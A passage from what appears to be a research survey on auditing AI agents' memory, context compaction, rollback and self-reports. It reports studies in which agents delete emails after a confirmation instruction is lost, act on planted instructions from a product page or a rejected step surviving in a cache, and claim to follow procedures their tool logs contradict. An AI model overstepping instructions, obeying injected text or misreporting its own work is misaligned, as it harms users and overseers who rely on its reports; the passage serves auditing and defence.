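In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) used fictional users so they could compare what an assistant had been told with what it stored. In June and July 2026, they opened free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app, then held scripted conversations as two fictional people. Each person had about 83 attributes, ranging from diet to health and finances, with values rare enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. In the main scripts, the attributes came up naturally, and the user never asked the assistant to remember anything.

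The researchers next deleted the chat history, left persistent memory in place and searched for the attributes in three ways. They read the memory page the product shows users, asked a general question about what the assistant remembered, and asked about each attribute separately. In a later round they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. The first three columns of figures below give the share of attributes found, and the last gives the share of answers to the separate questions that still disclosed the right value.

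| Assistant | Found by any method | On the memory page | By separate questions | Disclosed after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 30.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

On average, the separate questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page did. Two methods can also reveal the same number of attributes without revealing the same ones. For Claude, the page and the separate questions each revealed 21 attributes, but all the methods combined revealed 26, so no single method gave the full list. A system's denial is also weak evidence that it doesn't hold the information. Copilot denied having one fictional user's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it when the request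 was worded differently.

The effect of deletion varied widely. For Gemini, the share of answers disclosing an attribute fell from 10.3% with persistent memory on to zero after deletion, although other types of question still drew out a few facts. The share fell only from 35.0% to 26.7% for ChatGPT and from 24.8% to 23.8% for Copilot. A correct answer after deletion doesn't show where the fact was stored, and a provider might take longer than 48 hours to finish deleting. For attributes with few possible values, such as relationship status, a correct answer could also be a guess, but guessing is a poor explanation for why ChatGPT still disclosed a specific chronic illness or visa approval.

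An assistant can also use stored facts when it takes actions. In a small demonstration limited to Gemini, Jarin and colleagues used requests designed to draw out memories and had the assistant send emails to an outside address. They counted an attribute as coming from memory only if it appeared in the email but nowhere in the current session. Of the 83 attributes, 59 appeared at least once. An auditor with only the session log could see a home address in such an email but not how the assistant had obtained it.

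These results come from tests using two fictional people and free accounts, and the products keep changing. Meta AI and Perplexity were dropped from the study because their long-term memory features were removed while it was under way.

### Recovering facts from the memory store

An auditor with access to the whole memory store would not need to question the assistant, but would still have to interpret the store's contents. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such interpretation works with 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts covering skills, knowledge, past events, self-image and preferences about how to receive help. An agent helped each user with 31 ordinary tasks that gave the facts a chance to come up without naming them. A language model then tried to reconstruct every fact from the agent's memory, and another model scored the results from 0 to 1.

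The researchers describe the process as three steps, each of which can lose information:

user's state → what the user reveals → what the system stores → what a reader recovers

The study tested four memory systems and a version with no memory. All five completed over 99.8% of the tasks, so an auditor can't infer from task completion that an agent has kept an accurate picture of its user, or any picture at all. When the reading model had the full store, three of the memory systems scored between 0.61 and 0.62. When it received only the five entries that the system's own search returned for each fact, their scores fell to between 0.47 and 0.54. The fourth system's full store was too large for the reading model's context, and it scored 0.13. An auditor who uses AI to read a very large export could have the same problem.

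One of the three systems kept every message word for word, and it also scored only 0.62. The researchers judged that users had revealed most of the facts, so much of the shortfall must come from the difficulty of interpreting the text. A complete transcript therefore does not fully show what the agent could infer about a user.

Past events were the hardest to recover, scoring 0.42 to 0.45 with the full store and 0.23 to 0.35 through normal search, compared with more than 0.7 for preferences about help. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the need to connect an event with its context and consequences. A manager's approval of one refund is such an event, and a useful note about it has to keep the order, amount and date together. An export made today may also contain a note the agent's search missed on the day of the refund.

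### Retention and purpose

Some policies concern the stored data itself, including how long a company may keep it and what the company may use it for. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, give a formal definition of compliance with a privacy policy. They describe each use of data as a tuple with five parts: the data collected, the condition of collection, the purpose, the recipients and the retention period. An agent complies with policy P if

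P ⊨ (d, c_col, c_pro, c_dis, c_ret)

which means that the policy permits that combination. If an agent takes an email address from a user's prompt and passes it to Gmail to send a welcome message, a single run reveals the data, its source and its recipient. The other two parts are harder to establish.

AudAgent, their monitoring tool, estimates retention from reappearances. If data arrives at time t₀ and reappears at time t₁ without the user supplying it again, the tool records a retention period of t₁ − t₀. In the email example, the task takes three seconds, so the tool records three seconds. This is only a minimum, because the run would look the same whether the company deleted the address immediately afterwards or kept it for ten years. Under a 30-day limit, a reappearance on day 40 is evidence of a violation, but the lack of a reappearance doesn't prove deletion. Likewise, in the deletion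 tests by Jarin and colleagues, an assistant's failure to repeat a fact is weaker evidence of deletion than repeating it is of retention.

The purpose of data use is even harder to verify. Privacy policies often use broad phrases such as "to provide and improve our services", and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they couldn't infer detailed purposes from an agent's behaviour. Their tool only labels data as relevant or irrelevant, depending on whether the agent uses it later in the task. Relevant data can also be used for something the run doesn't show, such as advertising. The tool monitors agents whose control software runs on the user's device, so it can't detect what a provider does with the data on its servers. To judge retention or purpose, an auditor needs the provider's storage and deletion records and some account of which internal systems read the data.

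### Recommender systems as an older case

Social media companies used profiles to decide what each user sees long before AI agents had memories, and this has already caused difficulties for auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to be independently audited every year. These platforms must offer at least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling, and where they offer several options, they must let users switch between them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first published audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024.

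The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* reports that TikTok's auditor, KPMG, tested the controls and found that they did alter the recommendations. But according to Solarova and colleagues, KPMG wrote that it was "not able to determine" whether the controls had worked throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence on some of TikTok's changes to its systems. In the terms of the refund case, KPMG had evidence for the day of the test, but the question was undecidable for the other months. The same problem would arise with an agent whose operator kept changing its rules for saving or retrieving memories.

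The other auditors reached more favourable conclusions by different methods. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after a change of settings. According to the reports on Facebook and Instagram, the auditors checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. On the ban on profiling minors for advertising, Meta's auditors accepted users' stated ages. YouTube's auditors said they had validated the sorting of minors and adults, but they published no error rate. Solarova and colleagues point out that the auditor who admitted a limitation gave the negative conclusion, even though the others faced similar obstacles. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may contain stronger tests.

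A platform's explanation of its profiling can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed these accounts.

The researchers recommend adding tests with simulated users. To check whether minors are being profiled, an auditor could create accounts aged 14 to 17 and others aged 18 to 25, give both groups the same interests, and use the accounts for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor would then compare how many advertisements matched those interests. Under the proposed design, profiling counts as proven unless minors receive significantly fewer such advertisements than adults. That rule could find profiling where there is none, since a test with few accounts may fail to detect a real difference. The researchers also warn that simulated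 users behave unnaturally and that other teams often can't reproduce the results of such audits. Compact (2026) describes a third cycle of the same annual audits, for 2025–2026, so auditors' methods may have improved since the first reports.

### Choosing a method

Each way of investigating memories gives access to a different part of the process:

| Method | What an auditor can learn | What it misses |
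|---|---|---|
| Test accounts with built-up histories | How known facts affect outputs, and which facts come back later | The variety of real users' histories, and facts that are stored but never resurface |
| Data donation | What a system saved about real people, and from which conversations | People who don't volunteer, data missing from the company's copy, and which memories affected an action |
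| Memory export | The entries available on the day of the export | Entries changed or deleted since the action, and information that the export leaves out |
| Operator records | The exact entries in the context for one action, and the dates of changes and deletions | Anything the operator didn't log or doesn't hand over |

Donated data and test accounts work well together for answering questions about a whole product, such as whether it saves health information without being asked. Donated data shows what happens to real users, and a test account lets the auditor control what the system is told. Neither can settle a dispute about one past refund. For that, the auditor needs the operator's record of the entries in the context at the time, which is only as reliable as the operator's logging.

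If the retailer can produce the notes that the agent retrieved before paying on Ben's instruction, the auditor can repeat the request in a test account with and without them. Each version needs several runs because models can respond differently to identical input. If the agent usually pays when it has the note about small refunds and usually asks when it doesn't, the note probably influenced the original payment. The test works only if the retailer still has the same model and harness, because an update to either could change the result.

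## State that builds up and gets lost in long-running agents

Repeating a request with and without Ben's note works because the note stays the same throughout the test, but an agent's state keeps changing during a long run. The harness loads notes, shortens old conversation, merges memories and sometimes undoes a step. Any of these operations can change the information the model acts on.

### Eight transfers and three ways they fail

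Shah and Kathrotia treat each movement of state between an agent's stores as a transfer, and they distinguish eight:

| Transfer | What happens | Example from the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Outside content enters the working context | The agent looks up order 4471 |
| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions, tool definitions and memories | The note about the approval enters Wednesday's context |
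| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older parts of the context | Two days of messages shrink to a paragraph |
| Memory writing | The system saves information for later sessions | The agent notes the manager's approval |
| Consolidation | The system merges or rewrites saved memories | Several notes about the customer become one |
| Delegation | The agent passes a task and part of its state to another agent | A payments agent receives the order number and the word "approved" |
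| Action | The agent changes something in an outside system | The customer receives €620 |
| Rollback | The harness returns the agent to an earlier state | The harness undoes a failed payment attempt |

A transfer can fail by letting in unchecked content, losing something in a rewrite, or restoring only part of the state. An auditor therefore has to find out where a piece of text came from, whether it survived later rewrites, and whether a rollback restored everything.

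Agents often take in unchecked content through an observation. In one experiment cited by Shah and Kathrotia, a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved instructions from it to memory, and later recalled them on other websites. A log of only the later session would not include the product page. Rules also enter the context as ordinary text, so finding a rule there does not prove that anything enforced it. Another study they cite extracted security rules from agents' instruction files and found that 84–96% had no matching control in the harness.

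Errors can carry over from one transfer to the next. A very long tool result fills the context and triggers compaction early, and if the system then extracts memories from the summary, it stores the summary's mistakes as facts. Delegation adds more steps, and when researchers deliberately introduced faults into groups of agents, the faults spread further in longer chains. The available experiments mostly examine one transfer at a time, and according to Shah and Kathrotia, nobody has yet measured a complete chain that combines injected content, compaction, consolidation and a faulty rollback.

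### Compaction and the withdrawn approval

Suppose the manager withdraws the approval on Tuesday and also tells the agent, "Don't refund 4471 after all." The agent acknowledges the message and works on other orders. On Wednesday its context nears the limit, and the harness replaces the older messages with a summary that includes "Order 4471: manager approved €620 refund, customer is waiting." When the customer writes again, the agent pays the refund.

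The summary covers the task well enough for the agent to continue, which is usually the priority in compaction prompts. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the loss of side constraints, which are user instructions that restrict how the system may pursue a task without changing its goal. They apply until the user revokes them or their scope ends. The manager's message about order 4471 is much like a side constraint.

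In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how the OpenClaw agent had deleted emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. The incident prompted a study in which Wang and colleagues asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message asked the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards.

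The summary had lost the instruction in 28 of the 30 sessions where the agent deleted emails. Overall, 75 summaries omitted the instruction and 25 kept it, so the deletion rate was 37% without it and 8% with it. Most sessions with a missing instruction contained no violation, which makes good behaviour after compaction weak evidence that a constraint survived. Even when the first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions, so having the rule in the context did not guarantee compliance.

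The larger test placed one of 15 constraints in the first user message of a long conversation, compacted the conversation, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the constraint was still present. The compactors kept 17% of the constraints on average, but results varied widely. Keeping only the five latest turns lost practically every constraint, as expected, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the conditions. In one set of conversations, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations grew longer. With every compactor, constraints on process (how the system reaches an answer or action) survived least often.

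The researchers made many of these conversations by joining shorter ones, which could make an early constraint look less relevant than it would in real work. They therefore also examined 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them.

To measure the effect on behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave a model a choice between a compliant and a non-compliant answer and calculated "effective retention":

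ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

Here c_comp is the rate of compliant answers after compaction, c_full is the rate when the full conversation never contained the constraint, and c_ub is the rate when the constraint appears directly after the summary. Subtracting c_full removes the compliant answers the model would have given anyway. A score of 1 means compaction did not reduce compliance, and 0 means the model behaved as if nobody had stated the constraint. Across the three types of conversation, models complied about 54% of the time after compaction, compared with 94–98% when the constraint followed the summary.

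Much of this loss seems avoidable. When a small model copied constraints from the user's messages into a separate list and the harness added that list to the summary, over 90% of the constraints survived and compliance rose to 93–96%.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest that constraints disappear because compaction rewrites the context, not because it shortens it. They cite an experiment in which replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many coding tasks as summarising did. However, the experiment counted solved tasks, not surviving constraints. Keeping only the five latest turns also shortens the context without rewriting it, yet it removes any constraint stated only in earlier turns. Placeholders probably help because they replace tool results and leave the user's messages in place.

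### Which model wrote the summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether compaction also changes tool calls. Each session stated a rule, continued with ordinary work and ended with a request that would break the rule. With the full conversation in context, none of the seven models broke a rule, but after compaction they broke one in 30% of sessions. One task set a $100 limit on purchases without approval, which closely resembles the retailer's rule, and compaction raised the violation rate on that task by 43 percentage points.

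The violations occurred in sessions where compaction had dropped the rule. Three other models judged by majority vote whether the rule had survived in 81 of the compacted contexts. Agents broke it in none of the 18 sessions where it survived and in 40% of the other 63. Chen also gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule in 60% of runs. Adding the rule back to the same summary reduced that to zero.

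These tests used tight word limits, so they probably overstate how much is lost under looser ones. When Chen varied the limit, 300-word summaries kept 88% of the rules, while 15-word summaries kept only 23%.

Whether the agent broke the rule depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. In a smaller test on company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An auditor who knows only which model requested the refund could therefore look for the fault in that model when it is in the summary.

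The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule appeared. Compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, which the harness preserved, but it raised violations by 50 points when the same rules came from a user's instruction and by 45 points when they came from a saved memory. The retailer's €500 threshold could therefore survive in the system message while the manager's withdrawal, an ordinary message, is lost.

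In the refund case, an auditor with the complete session history would find the withdrawal followed by the payment and correctly return "violates". But the auditor might also wrongly conclude that the model had disregarded the manager, whose message was no longer in the model's context. Accounting for the missing message leaves the verdict ν in Nian and colleagues' audit tuple unchanged, but changes the responsible component r from the model to the compaction step. The retailer should therefore repair that step before it considers replacing the model.

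### Consolidation and the authority of a memory

Suppose instead that no manager approved the refund, but the customer wrote, "Your manager already approved this." If the memory system stores "Refund on 4471 approved by manager", the note is identical to one based on a real approval. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authority collapse". Consolidation keeps a claim but loses the source information that limits how the agent may use it.

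They define the error by comparing the uses that a stored memory implies with those that its source permits. Let p be a claim in history H, ℓ*(p, H) the correct authority label for it, and Π the set of uses that a label permits. If Π̂(m) is the set of uses that the stored memory m implies, a false upgrade occurs when

Π̂(m) ⊈ Π(ℓ*(p, H))

The memory appears to permit something that its source does not. This error can occur even when the remembered claim is true. For example, a calendar tool may correctly report that an hour is free, but that does not show that the user wants to book it.

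Zhan and colleagues used 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task. In one, the user stated the claim directly, while in the other it came only from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. They ran each pair through all 49 combinations of seven memory-writing methods and seven language models. Six of the methods were based on existing systems such as Mem0 and LangMem, but the team adapted their instructions to a common interface and did not test the complete products.

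At least one false upgrade occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The other combination had none because it kept none of the 350 claims. On average, the systems upgraded 17.8% of the claims from non-authorising sources, kept 8.2% with the right limits, and omitted the remaining 74%. So about two-thirds of the claims they did not omit gained authority they should not have had.

Omission also made some systems look safer than they were. In a separate test, instructions to keep the claim raised the share of upgrades from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the claim's source and any endorsement reduced the share to 9.9%.

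The lost limits affected later actions. When given a memory without its source, seven models took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases and the corresponding authorised action in 49.4%. The rates are nearly equal because the memory and task were the same in both, so the models could not distinguish them. In a test that ran from conversation to tool call, an agent took the unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases. Storing an authority label with each memory reduced this to zero, and the agent completed 140 authorised tasks, compared with 139 without the labels.

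The test treated every tool result as unendorsed. That would be too strict for the retailer, whose approval system is itself a tool. A usable scheme would have to distinguish a lookup in that system from a customer's email that arrives through another tool.

Memories can also become outdated without being rewritten. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which memory stores that only added entries performed worse than no memory once earlier facts had been reversed. Removing the contradicted entries maintained accuracy. If the retailer's agent stores the approval and the withdrawal as separate notes, a search on Wednesday might return only the approval.

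### Testing what a rollback leaves behind

A rollback may have to restore several stores at once. Deleting a failed step from the conversation does not recall an email or reverse a payment. Ding and colleagues also warn that an agent restored to an earlier point often words its next request slightly differently, so an outside system treats the retry as a new request. The retailer could then pay €620 twice on one approval, even though the restored conversation contains only one payment.

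The server's KV cache can also survive a rollback. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, studied what happens when an application deletes a rejected step from its transcript but continues the session with a cache computed while the step was still there. In their test, an agent had to deliver a confidential document to the one recipient its policy approved, but before the decision it received text naming a different recipient. The application rejected that step, deleted it from the transcript and told the agent to choose a recipient and deliver the document.

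If the document then goes to the wrong recipient, the cause could be the cache or some leftover text in the request. Zhang and Yang separated these causes by giving the model identical tokens at the decision and changing only the cached state. For each run, they tokenized the conversation, processed everything before the final instruction to fill the cache, and then gave the model only that instruction. Two further runs used no earlier cache, to show what the model would do with the rejected text plainly absent or present.

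| Run | What the model had processed before the final instruction | Deliveries to the wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Old cache | General instructions, task and rejected step, held in the cache | 25 of 63 |
| Rebuilt cache | General instructions and task, held in a new cache | 0 of 63 |
| Full restart | General instructions and task, processed again with the final instruction | 0 of 63 |
| Rejected text present | General instructions, task and rejected step, processed again with the final instruction | 25 of 63 |

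In all 63 cases, the researchers checked that the first two runs received the same tokens at the decision and that these did not include the wrong recipient's name. The old cache also gave the same outcome as the visible text in every case, as though the step had never been deleted.

The 63 cases combine seven open-weight models with three ways for the text to arrive (a retrieved document, a tool result or a user message) and three strengths of wording. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each case had a fixed outcome. In 63 matching control cases, the rejected step named the approved recipient, and every delivery went to that recipient.

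Zhang and Yang replaced only the wrong recipient's name with an equal number of neutral tokens, leaving everything else unchanged, and all 25 wrong deliveries disappeared. This suggests that the name caused the errors, rather than the longer cache changing the position of later tokens. Rejected text that merely stated a recipient, without giving a command, changed the decision in 7 of 21 cases, compared with 10 of 21 for the most forceful wording.

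The models differed greatly in how often they chose the wrong recipient. Two did so in all nine of their cases, another did so in six cases, another did so once, and three never did. Size did not explain the difference, since the smallest model failed every time, but one 14-billion-parameter model failed once and another of the same size never failed.

Zhang and Yang repeated the test with LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents with its own rollback function. They checked LangGraph's saved state and confirmed that the rollback had removed the rejected text. Five models still made 25 wrong deliveries in 45 cases. LangGraph had restored the transcript correctly, but its guarantees don't cover the server's cache. An auditor who inspected LangGraph's saved state would have found a successful rollback.

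Telling the models to ignore rejected content only reduced wrong deliveries from 25 to 14. Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the right length, and restoring an earlier copy each eliminated them.

### Clean behaviour and clean state

Zhang and Yang state precisely what a rollback should achieve. Let L* be the transcript that remains after the rollback, κ(L*) the cache that a fresh reading of L* would produce, and K′ the cache that the server actually holds. The state is clean if

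K′ = κ(L*)

A weaker requirement concerns only the resulting actions. If f(K, x) is the action that follows from cache K and new input x, it requires

f(K′, x) = f(κ(L*), x) for every decision x

Because a clean state guarantees the same actions, a difference in actions proves that a rollback failed. But matching actions in a limited number of comparisons can't prove that it succeeded. The three models that always chose the approved recipient still had the rejected step in their caches, and another prompt or a later update to the model might cause them to act differently.

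The finding applies to systems that keep a session's cache and continue from it after a rollback. Many servers, including the open-source vLLM, reuse cached entries only for text that is present in the new request, so their caches cannot bring deleted text back. Zhang and Yang tested only open-weight models and list the internal caches of commercial providers as unknown. Shah and Kathrotia note that auditors cannot directly check a commercial service that hides its cache, so they have to rely on the provider's account or have the harness resend the whole conversation without the old session. The test cases were also designed to expose the fault, so the result of 25 of 63 does not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

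### Reading the records afterwards

Even if no one tampers with it, a transcript can mislead an auditor about what text is affecting the model. A complete transcript still contains the withdrawal that compaction removed from the model's context, and an accurate transcript lacks text that still affects the model after a faulty rollback leaves the cache in place. Saving the exact working context for each step solves the first problem, but in the cache study even the exact text of the final request would not have explained the wrong deliveries. The auditor would also need to know which earlier text the cache came from.

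A memory's current text, like the approval's current status, may differ from what it was on the day of the refund. Suppose that on Thursday the retailer's system merges its notes into "4471: refunded €620, approval withdrawn." An auditor who reads this in June might conclude that the agent knew about the withdrawal when it paid, although Wednesday's note mentioned only the approval. Ding and colleagues observe more generally that without recorded provenance (the origin of a piece of information and the steps by which it reached an action), an audit can inspect only the state's current value. Public documentation for assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude Code describes how to view, edit or delete memories, but rarely how to trace a memory to its sources or find out which permissions applied when the system wrote it.

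Research has concentrated on retrieving and writing state. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 88 deal with audit, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback. None of them reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeds or what resources it takes. A work can count in several categories, and the survey doesn't cover every relevant work. However, its search specifically targeted governance and rollback, which should have made these topics look more common than they are.

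Their own pilot test gives some idea of what current memory designs leave out. It put several systems through nine sequences of events, including restarts, conflicting instructions, deletions and withdrawn permissions, then checked whether they met 15 obligations. A reference program written to follow the rules met all 15. Three systems that stored the events as plain text each met seven, and two that extracted short facts from the events met four and three.

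The plain-text systems could usually report that someone had deleted a value, but they failed to report the current permissions after a withdrawal, point out a conflict between two people's instructions, or record a rollback. Putting the entire history in the model's context did not help, and neither did using other models with up to eight billion parameters. The same gap appeared in three more realistic episodes, including a customer refund with an approval policy and an outdated retry. There the reference program met all nine obligations and the plain-text systems met four.

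The pilot was small, and its obligations depend on information these stores had no dedicated fields for. Ding and colleagues did not test whether adding a permission version, a list of deletions and a source label to the same stores would close the gap. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that source labels, at least, can make a large difference.

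## Reasoning text, self-reports and internal activations as evidence

An auditor can check whether a refund complied with the refund rule by comparing the dated history of approvals with the time of the transfer, without knowing why the model requested the payment. Other rules depend on the model's processing. The retailer might let the agent read a customer's health information only to process a return, forbid it to consider nationality when choosing whom to ask for proof of purchase, or forbid it to deceive customers. Two agents could make the same tool calls and send the same messages even if only one of them followed these rules.

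An auditor can check some such rules from the outside. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, distinguishes an input that supports an action from one that triggers it. For example, a planted instruction can trigger a payment without giving a good reason for it. According to the survey, more logging cannot establish that an action depended on an input. The auditor has to rerun the step with the input changed or removed, or use a system that tracks how information flows through the run. For the rule on nationality, the auditor could submit pairs of requests that differ only in the customer's nationality and compare how often the agent asks for proof. This test would miss an agent that inferred nationality from a name or address that was the same in both requests.

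Purpose and deception are harder to test this way. Whether an agent deceived a customer depends on what information it had when it made a false statement and, under most definitions, whether it was trying to mislead. Auditors have looked for evidence in the agent's statements about itself, the reasoning text it produces before answering, and its activations.

### Measuring what is hidden and what matters

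Information theory has separate measures for how much of the internal state is hidden and how much of that hidden state is relevant to the action. Let T be the visible trace (the auditor's record up to the action), S the internal state at that moment, and A the action. Entropy, written H, is average uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of one bit. H(S|T) is the uncertainty about the internal state that remains after the auditor reads the trace.

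The other measure is conditional mutual information. By the standard definition, which *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) sets out, it is the amount by which learning the action would reduce that remaining uncertainty:

I(S;A|T) = H(S|T) − H(S|A,T)

The measure is symmetric, so it also gives the number of bits that the hidden state would reveal about the action.

Suppose the retailer's log omits two facts that the harness loads into the context: whether a saved note records a manager's approval, and whether the customer's profile asks for a formal tone. Given the log, the two facts are independent, and each is equally likely to be true or false. The agent pays exactly when the note records an approval. There are four equally likely states, so H(S|T) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once the auditor learns whether the agent paid, only the preferred tone remains unknown, so H(S|A,T) = 1 bit.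 Therefore, I(S;A|T) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

| What the operator adds to the log | Uncertainty about the hidden facts | Information they carry about the action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| The preferred tone | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The note | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Logging either fact halves the uncertainty, but only the note helps explain the payment. An operator that reported only how much of its state it logged would get the same credit for logging either one.

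Hidden facts can also matter only in combination. If the agent paid when exactly one of two hidden facts was true, an auditor could predict the payment from both facts together but not from either alone. An auditor who tested the facts one at a time would wrongly dismiss both. Averages can also understate rare effects. If a hidden instruction is present in 1% of runs and changes an otherwise fixed action every time, I(S;A|T) is only about 0.08 bits, but the instruction may be responsible for every violation.

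An auditor can't calculate either measure from an ordinary log. An agent that follows the note and an agent that pays at random could both pay half the time, but the hidden note carries one bit about the first agent's action and none about the second's. An auditor can sometimes set limits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the capacity of a noiseless channel depends on how many different outputs it can produce, so an unlogged field with eight possible values can hide at most three bits. Rerunning the agent with a hidden fact changed can show that the fact affects the action. However, neither measure takes the policy into account. Even if the log included the note and left no hidden state that affected the payment, the auditor would still have to find out whether the manager had withdrawn the approval.

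### Promises that the tool log contradicts

A self-report is a system's statement about its own conduct or state, such as "I checked that the approval is still valid." *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared such statements with tool logs when a user had told the model how to do a task, for instance by opening each file individually instead of running a script over all of them. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which a model claimed to follow the procedure minus the share in which the log showed that it did.

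In the main experiment, six models worked through 50 files under four wordings of the request, with ten sessions for each combination of model and wording. Under the default wording, no model read the files individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but followed it in none.

The default result probably makes the problem look more universal than it is. Shin gives the wording for that condition as "check these files", which doesn't itself rule out a batch tool. When the request included "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied 90–100% of the time, though GPT-4o stayed at 0% and Llama 3.3 70B reached only 10%. In other experiments, removing the batch tools raised average compliance from 0% to 75%, and a single mid-session correction produced compliance in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it.

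Compliance also varied with the procedure. When told to, models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time, but they masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. The masking task offered no batch tool, so the convenience of one can't explain the failure. Shin suggests that training rewards detailed explanations but not doing steps in the right order. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

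### Whether text alone can reveal the gap

Shin also argues that no reader, human or AI, can detect the gap from a model's text alone. The argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information about where it came from. Let Y be the text and B the model's behaviour. Shin defines a residual, the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict:

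D = B − E[B|Y]

Here E[B|Y] is the best prediction of the behaviour from the text. By the theorem, I(D; f(Y)) = 0 for any judgement f(Y) that a reader bases on the text.

The inequality is sound, but the conclusion also requires D to be statistically independent of Y. Shin lists this as an assumption, which comes close to assuming the result. If B is 1 for a compliant session and 0 for any other, D is independent of the text only when the text never changes the probability of compliance or always reveals whether the session was compliant. Real cases often fall between these two extremes. For example, if sessions with detailed notes on every file are more often compliant, the notes are partial evidence and the theorem doesn't apply.

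*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) derives a more useful limit. If an agent's message depends only on the task, it carries no information about a private fact. If the message departs from the one the task dictates with probability ε, and there are K possible messages, the information it carries is at most

h₂(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

where h₂(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. With 16 possible messages and departures in 1% of cases, the limit is about 0.12 bits. A statement is therefore good evidence only if the agent would have written something else had it acted differently. A model that always writes "I read each file individually" gives the auditor no information by doing so.

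Shin's experiment with readers suggests that the texts in that study were poor evidence, but it doesn't prove that all texts are. Nine people without special expertise classified 29 texts as compliant, falsely compliant or partly compliant. Their agreement was slight (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the majority recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Six language models given the same texts averaged between 40% and 53% correct, and the best result was 60%. Shin compares this with 33% for random guessing, but always answering "compliant" would have scored 52%. Automatic scoring of the tool logs was at least 95% accurate on the simpler question of whether a session complied.

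For the refund, a logged call to the approval system on Wednesday is much stronger evidence of a check than the agent's statement that it made one. The auditor can also compare the call's result with the approval system's own history.

### What a companion agent claimed about its memory

Some self-reports concern processes that leave no tool calls. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion agent they had built and run for about a month in the Slack workspace of nine colleagues. Lita stored facts about each user, observations about their habits, and a first-person account of how it was changing. Ikeda and Ishikawa compared Lita's self-description with users' ratings, the memory system's write logs and the source code, and classified each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. "Unresolved" serves much the same purpose as "undecidable" in a compliance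 audit.

The store of facts worked. All 253 entries survived, Lita retrieved 39 of them more than once, and users rated its memory of past conversations at 66.7% of the scale. The other two stores were supposed to merge repeated observations and raise the system's confidence in them, but never did. To match entries, the system split each one at its spaces and looked for at least three shared words. It could not find them because the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words.

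As a result, the system discarded 73.6% of its 402 observations about users, and it kept the smallest share for those who talked to it most. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the user with the most messages and 10 of 15 about the user with the fewest. Users still rated the statement that Lita "understood my interests" at 50%, the midpoint. They were more sceptical that it was changing through its conversations, and only one of the nine agreed that it was.

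The source code and logs contradicted the claim that the designed process had run. They did not settle whether Lita partly understood its users in other ways, since the remaining observations still reached the model, and Ikeda and Ishikawa left the question open. Users can notice when an agent remembers or forgets something they told it, but they get no message when an observation is discarded. A short extract from the write logs was enough to reveal both failures.

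The study was small, and because its questionnaire was anonymous, the researchers could not match users' ratings to their logs. Users also rated claims that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted from the stored narrative and one of the researchers had revised, rather than Lita's exact words. Still, the study gives auditors a practical reason to request write logs along with an export of the memory store, because an export of the surviving entries would not have shown how many the system had discarded.

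### How often reasoning text mentions an influence

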